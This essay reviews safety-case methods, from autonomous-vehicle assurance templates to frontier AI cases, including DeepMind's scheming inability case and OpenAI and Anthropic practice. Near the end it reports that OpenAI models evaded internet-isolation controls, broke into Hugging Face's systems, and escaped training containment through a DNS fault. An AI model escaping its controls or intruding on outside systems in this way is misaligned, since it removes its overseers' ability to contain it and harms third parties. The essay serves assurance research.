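Bloomfield and colleagues matched the evidence published at the time with claims it might support, to find out which claims were feasible. They called these claims "rather speculative". In one set of tests, YOLOv3, a later version of the golf cart's object detector, found at least 87% of traffic lights, with a precision of at least 0.85. These results support a claim about a vehicle only if the test images resemble the roads where it will drive. In another study, a YOLO detector's combined score for precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.85 on German images but 0.51 on American ones.

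Adding a satellite position and a map of known traffic lights greatly improved the results, and the combined system recognised 96% of red lights within 100 metres. Most of the remaining errors were missed lights, usually distant ones. A vehicle that knows where to expect a light can treat any light it fails to detect as red. The safety case then has to show that someone keeps the map up to date.

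The figures for whole vehicles were worse. California requires companies to report disengagements, when the automation gives up control or the human test driver takes over. From 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles, the authors derived an example claim of at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. They put the figure for ordinary cars at about 2. They don't show how they reached 89, but the number matches a standard upper bound for random events if every disengagement counts as a crash. An average of up to about 129 events is compatible with a count of 110, and 129 in 1.45 million miles is 89 per million. (The appendix gives a rate of 76 disengagements per million miles, which implies the slightly longer distance.)

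The figure of 89 is far too high as an estimate of crashes. Simulations by Google and Waymo suggested that only about one in five of the test drivers' interventions had prevented a collision. If that applied to all disengagements, the rate would be about 15 per million miles. This is still several times the rate for ordinary cars, which is 2 in the table and 4.7 in the appendix.

These numbers are now out of date. In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that driverless Waymo cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. The researchers had to judge from written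 descriptions which of Waymo's incidents a reasonable person would have reported, so the comparison isn't exact.

In its own analysis, Waymo (2026) likewise found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 220 million driverless miles up to March 2026. Waymo puts the rates per million miles at 0.71 for its cars and 3.91 for human drivers, after raising the human figure to allow for unreported crashes.

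A record like this is much stronger evidence than anything available for the templates in 2021, but it applies only to one company's vehicles on the kinds of road where they already drive. It is less useful to the developer of a new vehicle before release, and it does not show which sensor or guard is responsible for the result.

### What they left out, and York's alternative

Bloomfield and colleagues do not fully cover the division of work between people and automation, the assurance of machine-learning platforms, or principles such as fairness. They mention the security code PAS 11281, but put the analysis of possible attackers outside the monitor template. This is a significant gap, given how much an attacker could do to the golf cart.

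They had also not yet applied the templates to a specific vehicle, which they named as their next step. Early readers had responded well, but that is weak evidence that a team could fill in the difficult side claims. The monitor architecture and a CAE argument about reliability soon appeared in ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report written to advise the UK's nuclear regulator. The report took the ideas into another industry, but it was not a safety case for a particular machine.

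The University of York published a rival approach, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), in the same month as the final version of the templates. AMLAS ties the argument to the work of building a model. Its process has six stages: setting the scope of the assurance, writing safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN argument pattern with the evidence from that stage. If verification fails, the team may have to return to the data or even to the requirements.

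In one of their examples, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. At 50 metres, the detector must identify people on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The team turns this into a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them. A developer can test that on labelled images, but the team must separately justify the 10% limit.

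AMLAS is probably easier for a development team to follow, because it specifies what to do and what to produce at each step. It is also narrower, since Hawkins and colleagues cover only the machine-learning component, focus on models trained in advance from labelled examples, and assume that the safety requirements for the whole system are already correct. Adelard's templates include arguments for those requirements, the monitor and later changes. An AMLAS argument could support Adelard's claim about the camera. Under AMLAS, a team can set less strict requirements for a network when a conventional component backs it up. The question of whether fog would disable that component too belongs in the wider safety case, where an engineer could address it with Adelard's monitor template.

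## What have these methods contributed to safety cases for frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Since 2024, some of the companies that build them, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have shown interest in safety cases. Adelard's methods reached this field mainly through work published after the 2019 article. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, lists 20 works that cite the article. That count probably misses many preprints, and much of the writing on frontier safety cases appears as preprints, but it isn't evidence of a large following. The 2021 templates, the CAE blocks and Assurance 2.0 have had a more visible influence.

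### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) set out to make assurance cases stricter. Many existing cases use inductive steps, in which the subclaims make the claim above them likely but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want deductive steps, in which true subclaims guarantee the claim. A step that divides a claim by hazard, for instance, is deductive only if the list of hazards is complete, so the engineers have to state this as a side claim and find evidence for it. They have to acknowledge any gap they cannot close. While the design is still changing, a software tool can insert a placeholder side claim, "something missing here", which stays unsupported until somebody replaces it.

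A deductive argument is no more certain than its premises, but all the doubt is in explicit statements, where a critic can find it.

Bloomfield and Rushby are also stricter about evidence. It is not enough that a test result fits a claim, because it might fit the opposite claim (the counterclaim) almost as well. They recommend borrowing from confirmation theory, the branch of philosophy that studies how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One popular measure comes from Kemeny and Oppenheim:

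[P(E|C) − P(E|not C)] / [P(E|C) + P(E|not C)]

P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E|not C) is the probability of seeing it if C is false. The result lies between −1 and 1. A value near zero means the evidence barely distinguishes a true claim from a false one, and a negative value means the evidence counts against the claim.

Suppose a good detector on the hospital shuttle would pass its track trials with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.1. The measure is then 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. But if the developers tuned the detector to the dummies, a bad one might pass with probability 0.6, and the measure falls to 0.3/1.5 = 0.2, even though the test result is the same. An assessor who was already 90% sure of the detector would be 93% sure after the weaker test, and someone who didn't know the starting point could mistake that figure for strong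 support from the test.

In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer labels such as low, medium and high. In their example, a team has checked a test oracle, the means of judging whether a test outcome is correct, against an earlier version of a system whose requirements have since changed slightly. Bloomfield and Rushby give this evidence a weight of zero. That seems too harsh, since success on the unchanged requirements makes it at least slightly more likely that the oracle is sound. But asking about the counterclaim did reveal that the check was based on outdated requirements.

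As in the 2021 templates, engineers record defeaters in the case itself. Assurance 2.0 also requires them to search for defeaters systematically and answer each one. They either show that the doubt is unfounded or change the system or the case. They may knowingly accept some residual doubts after examining them. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion. A critic can test this by writing a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite of the top claim. These devices are meant to counter confirmation bias, a danger for people whose job is to argue that their own system is safe. But nobody can prove that a search for doubts was complete, so calling a case indefeasible still requires judgement.

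### Guards around a model that nobody fully understands

Critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands. By the formula for road miles, −ln(0.05)/F, testers would need about three billion demands without a failure to show this with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025) that testing alone is insufficient for anything beyond everyday risks. For conventional systems, engineers compensate with a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

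Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning at present. Developers arrive at a model's behaviour by experiment, using a limited set of examples, and its inner workings are too opaque to justify confidence. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". Their "dependability perspective" is to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with guards and layers of defence, much as in the 2021 templates. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to gain confidence in the model itself through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They see a spectrum between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the model behaving well.

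The dependability perspective is hard to apply in pure form even to a car, because a guard needs machine learning to detect other vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore allow the first guards to use some AI, as long as simpler or different guards monitor them and the last layer is conventionally engineered.

Guards are harder to apply to general-purpose models, because a guard can catch an error only if someone has defined what counts as one. For a vehicle, engineers can define errors by speed, distance and position in the lane. A chatbot may write code, discuss symptoms and draft contracts, and whether an answer is harmful often depends on who asked and why. Conventional software can still enforce some limits that are easy to state, such as a ban on internet access during training. Judging the content of an answer usually takes another model, which may miss the same errors.

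Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the strategy has to change for general-purpose AI, and they give much more weight to resilience, meaning recovery after something has gone wrong. They say resilience is not directly applicable where a failure would be irreversible or existential, although the same techniques could help to detect near misses early. So for the worst harms feared from frontier AI, their approach provides warnings and partial barriers, but much less of the strong assurance it can offer for a machine with a well-defined job.

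### The cyber inability template

The clearest documented link from Adelard to frontier AI is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute. They state that the 2021 templates influenced how they structured their case, and they take decomposition and substitution from the CAE blocks.

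They make a four-step inability argument, which is an argument that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm even with no safeguards in place.

1. The developer lists risk models, each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In one of them, a person without technical expertise uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice.
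2. The developer concentrates on the easiest of these attacks, on the reasoning that a model which cannot help with them is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. Substitution replaces each attack with proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The side claim is that the tasks represent real attacks well enough.
4. The developer measures the model's performance in several settings, which may include people working with its help, and argues that the tests were good enough to reveal what it can do.

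The third step is the same kind of substitution as replacing patients with dummies on a test track, and the side claim is again the main source of doubt. Goemans and colleagues offer the template as a proof of concept. They think a case covering every risk from a frontier model is not feasible today, and warn that methods from other industries may not transfer well. They chose a qualitative threshold for acceptable risk because they thought nobody could reliably evaluate a numerical one.

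### Confidence in a whole case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put numbers on the cyber template with the help of Assurance 2.0. They took a small fragment with seven components, all of which have to hold, and asked how sure a developer must be of each to have 95% confidence in the whole. If the doubts are independent, the seven probabilities multiply, so each must be at least:

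p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.993

The other method adds up the doubts. The total may not exceed 0.05, so each component can contribute at most:

0.05 / 7 ≈ 0.007

This again means about 99.3% confidence in each. Adding the doubts never understates the total doubt, even when they are related, because the chance that at least one thing goes wrong is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. For a case with a hundred components, both methods would require 99.95% confidence in each.

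It is hard to imagine what evidence would justify 99.3% confidence in a statement such as "these exercises represent real attacks". Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find such confidence very difficult to justify, especially for judgements about the future. They tried to make the estimates more repeatable by having language models play a panel of experts. That may make the estimates somewhat less arbitrary, but they can still be wrong. They conclude that the numbers are hard to justify, though producing them can improve a safety case.

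They also caution that the result applies to independent claims that must all be true. A case that supports one claim with several different arguments might do better. Two arguments that each deserve 80% confidence would together give 96% if they failed independently, since both would fail only 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 91% because the arguments would tend to fail together, which is also why a second camera often helps less than expected.

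### The review of DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers do not share. DeepMind argued that causing such harm would require both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (a working knowledge of the model's own circumstances), and that the model lacked at least one of these.

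For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months examining this argument with Assurance 2.0. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually explicit, but found serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. DeepMind also had not explained whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers found no published hazard analysis and no description of the complete system, including any tools the model could use.

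They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved deception, only access to a sensitive system and the failure of ordinary checks. The CrowdStrike example works well, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold. Both were also accidents, and a model that meant to do harm might need some stealth to get a dangerous change approved. Still, the examples show that DeepMind needed a better argument for requiring so much stealth.

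The reviewers found that the evidence gave moderate support to the claim that the model performed poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They did not estimate confidence in the whole case. Such an estimate is most useful once an argument is logically sound and its authors have dealt with the defeaters, and the reviewers thought this one had not reached that point.

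The review is also a modest test of Assurance 2.0, though hardly an independent one, since Bloomfield took part. The two people who weighed the evidence with confirmation theory found the exercise valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". The reviewers also objected that DeepMind relied only on tests of the finished product, with no assurance of its development process or organisation. This is a change of emphasis from Adelard's 2010 slogan, which put achievement above effort.

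They judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it only as research. They added that the gaps in the case reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

### Criticism and defence

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) take the complaint about process much further. They work at the University of York, where GSN and AMLAS originated. They think frontier AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the practice behind it. In aviation, engineers build the case throughout a system's life, from early design to retirement, and record in it how they found and reduced each hazard. Frontier AI researchers mostly start with a finished model and argue that tests have revealed nothing dangerous. Feakins, Habli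 and Morgan write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of the engineering decisions behind it, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the cyber template for resting the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The evidence is that the developer will monitor for new kinds of attack, revise the case if any appear, and respond effectively. The missing argument matters because all of this could be true of a model that makes a new kind of attack possible. A deductive step would have required Goemans and colleagues to weaken the claim or add a side claim that the response will always come in time.

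Feakins and colleagues report the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Presumably he worries that people who have to argue for safety will stop looking for danger. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. This answers only part of the objection, because a developer can still choose which evidence to emphasise. Countercases and outside reviewers address that problem more directly.

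Buhl, Sett and colleagues defended the approach in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), before these criticisms appeared. They argue that writing down an explicit argument helps developers and outsiders find mistakes in it, and that safety cases suit a fast-moving field because they do not prescribe particular methods. They concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do. They also mention that some industries start a case before development and update it throughout a system's life, so they would probably accept part of York's criticism. Goemans and colleagues argue that even an imperfect case makes reasoning more rigorous and shows exactly where people disagree. The DeepMind review supports this point, since the reviewers could attack the premise about stealth because DeepMind had stated it.

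Heidy Khlaaf, who wrote the 2019 article with three others, has since worked on the risk assessment that should come before any safety-case argument. Goemans and colleagues credit her with trying to harmonise the terminology of AI assurance and with a comprehensive framework for assessing risk. They cite this work as a source of principles for safety cases, though safety cases are not its main subject.

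### Current practice at OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers now use parts of this reasoning, though not yet as rigorously as the nuclear industry. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, recommends structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

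OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes defence in depth across research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can yet prevent harm by itself. OpenAI relies more on alignment once staff or the public use the model.

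This is close to the dependability perspective, at least in the research stage. But defence in depth is common in safety engineering, so the resemblance is no evidence that OpenAI took the idea from Adelard. OpenAI's recent experience also shows why one layer is not enough. In July 2026 its models evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A cyber inability argument would not be credible for models like these. On 20 September an agent in training found another way out, through a fault in the service that translates internet names into addresses. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

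Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) organizes its section on misalignment into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim, that "threat modeling is sufficient", serves as a side claim about completeness. Another is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Four subclaims support it, ranging from experience with earlier models to the results of Anthropic's own alignment assessment. Each on its own supports only a weaker conclusion, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Barrett and colleagues thought this kind of structure might do better than a chain of claims that must all be true. How much better depends on whether the four lines of evidence could all be misleading for the same reason.

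In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the access that Anthropic later described in an announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but altered no conclusions. A reviewer working on these terms can test an argument's logic but has little means of checking its evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

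METR had much greater access for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
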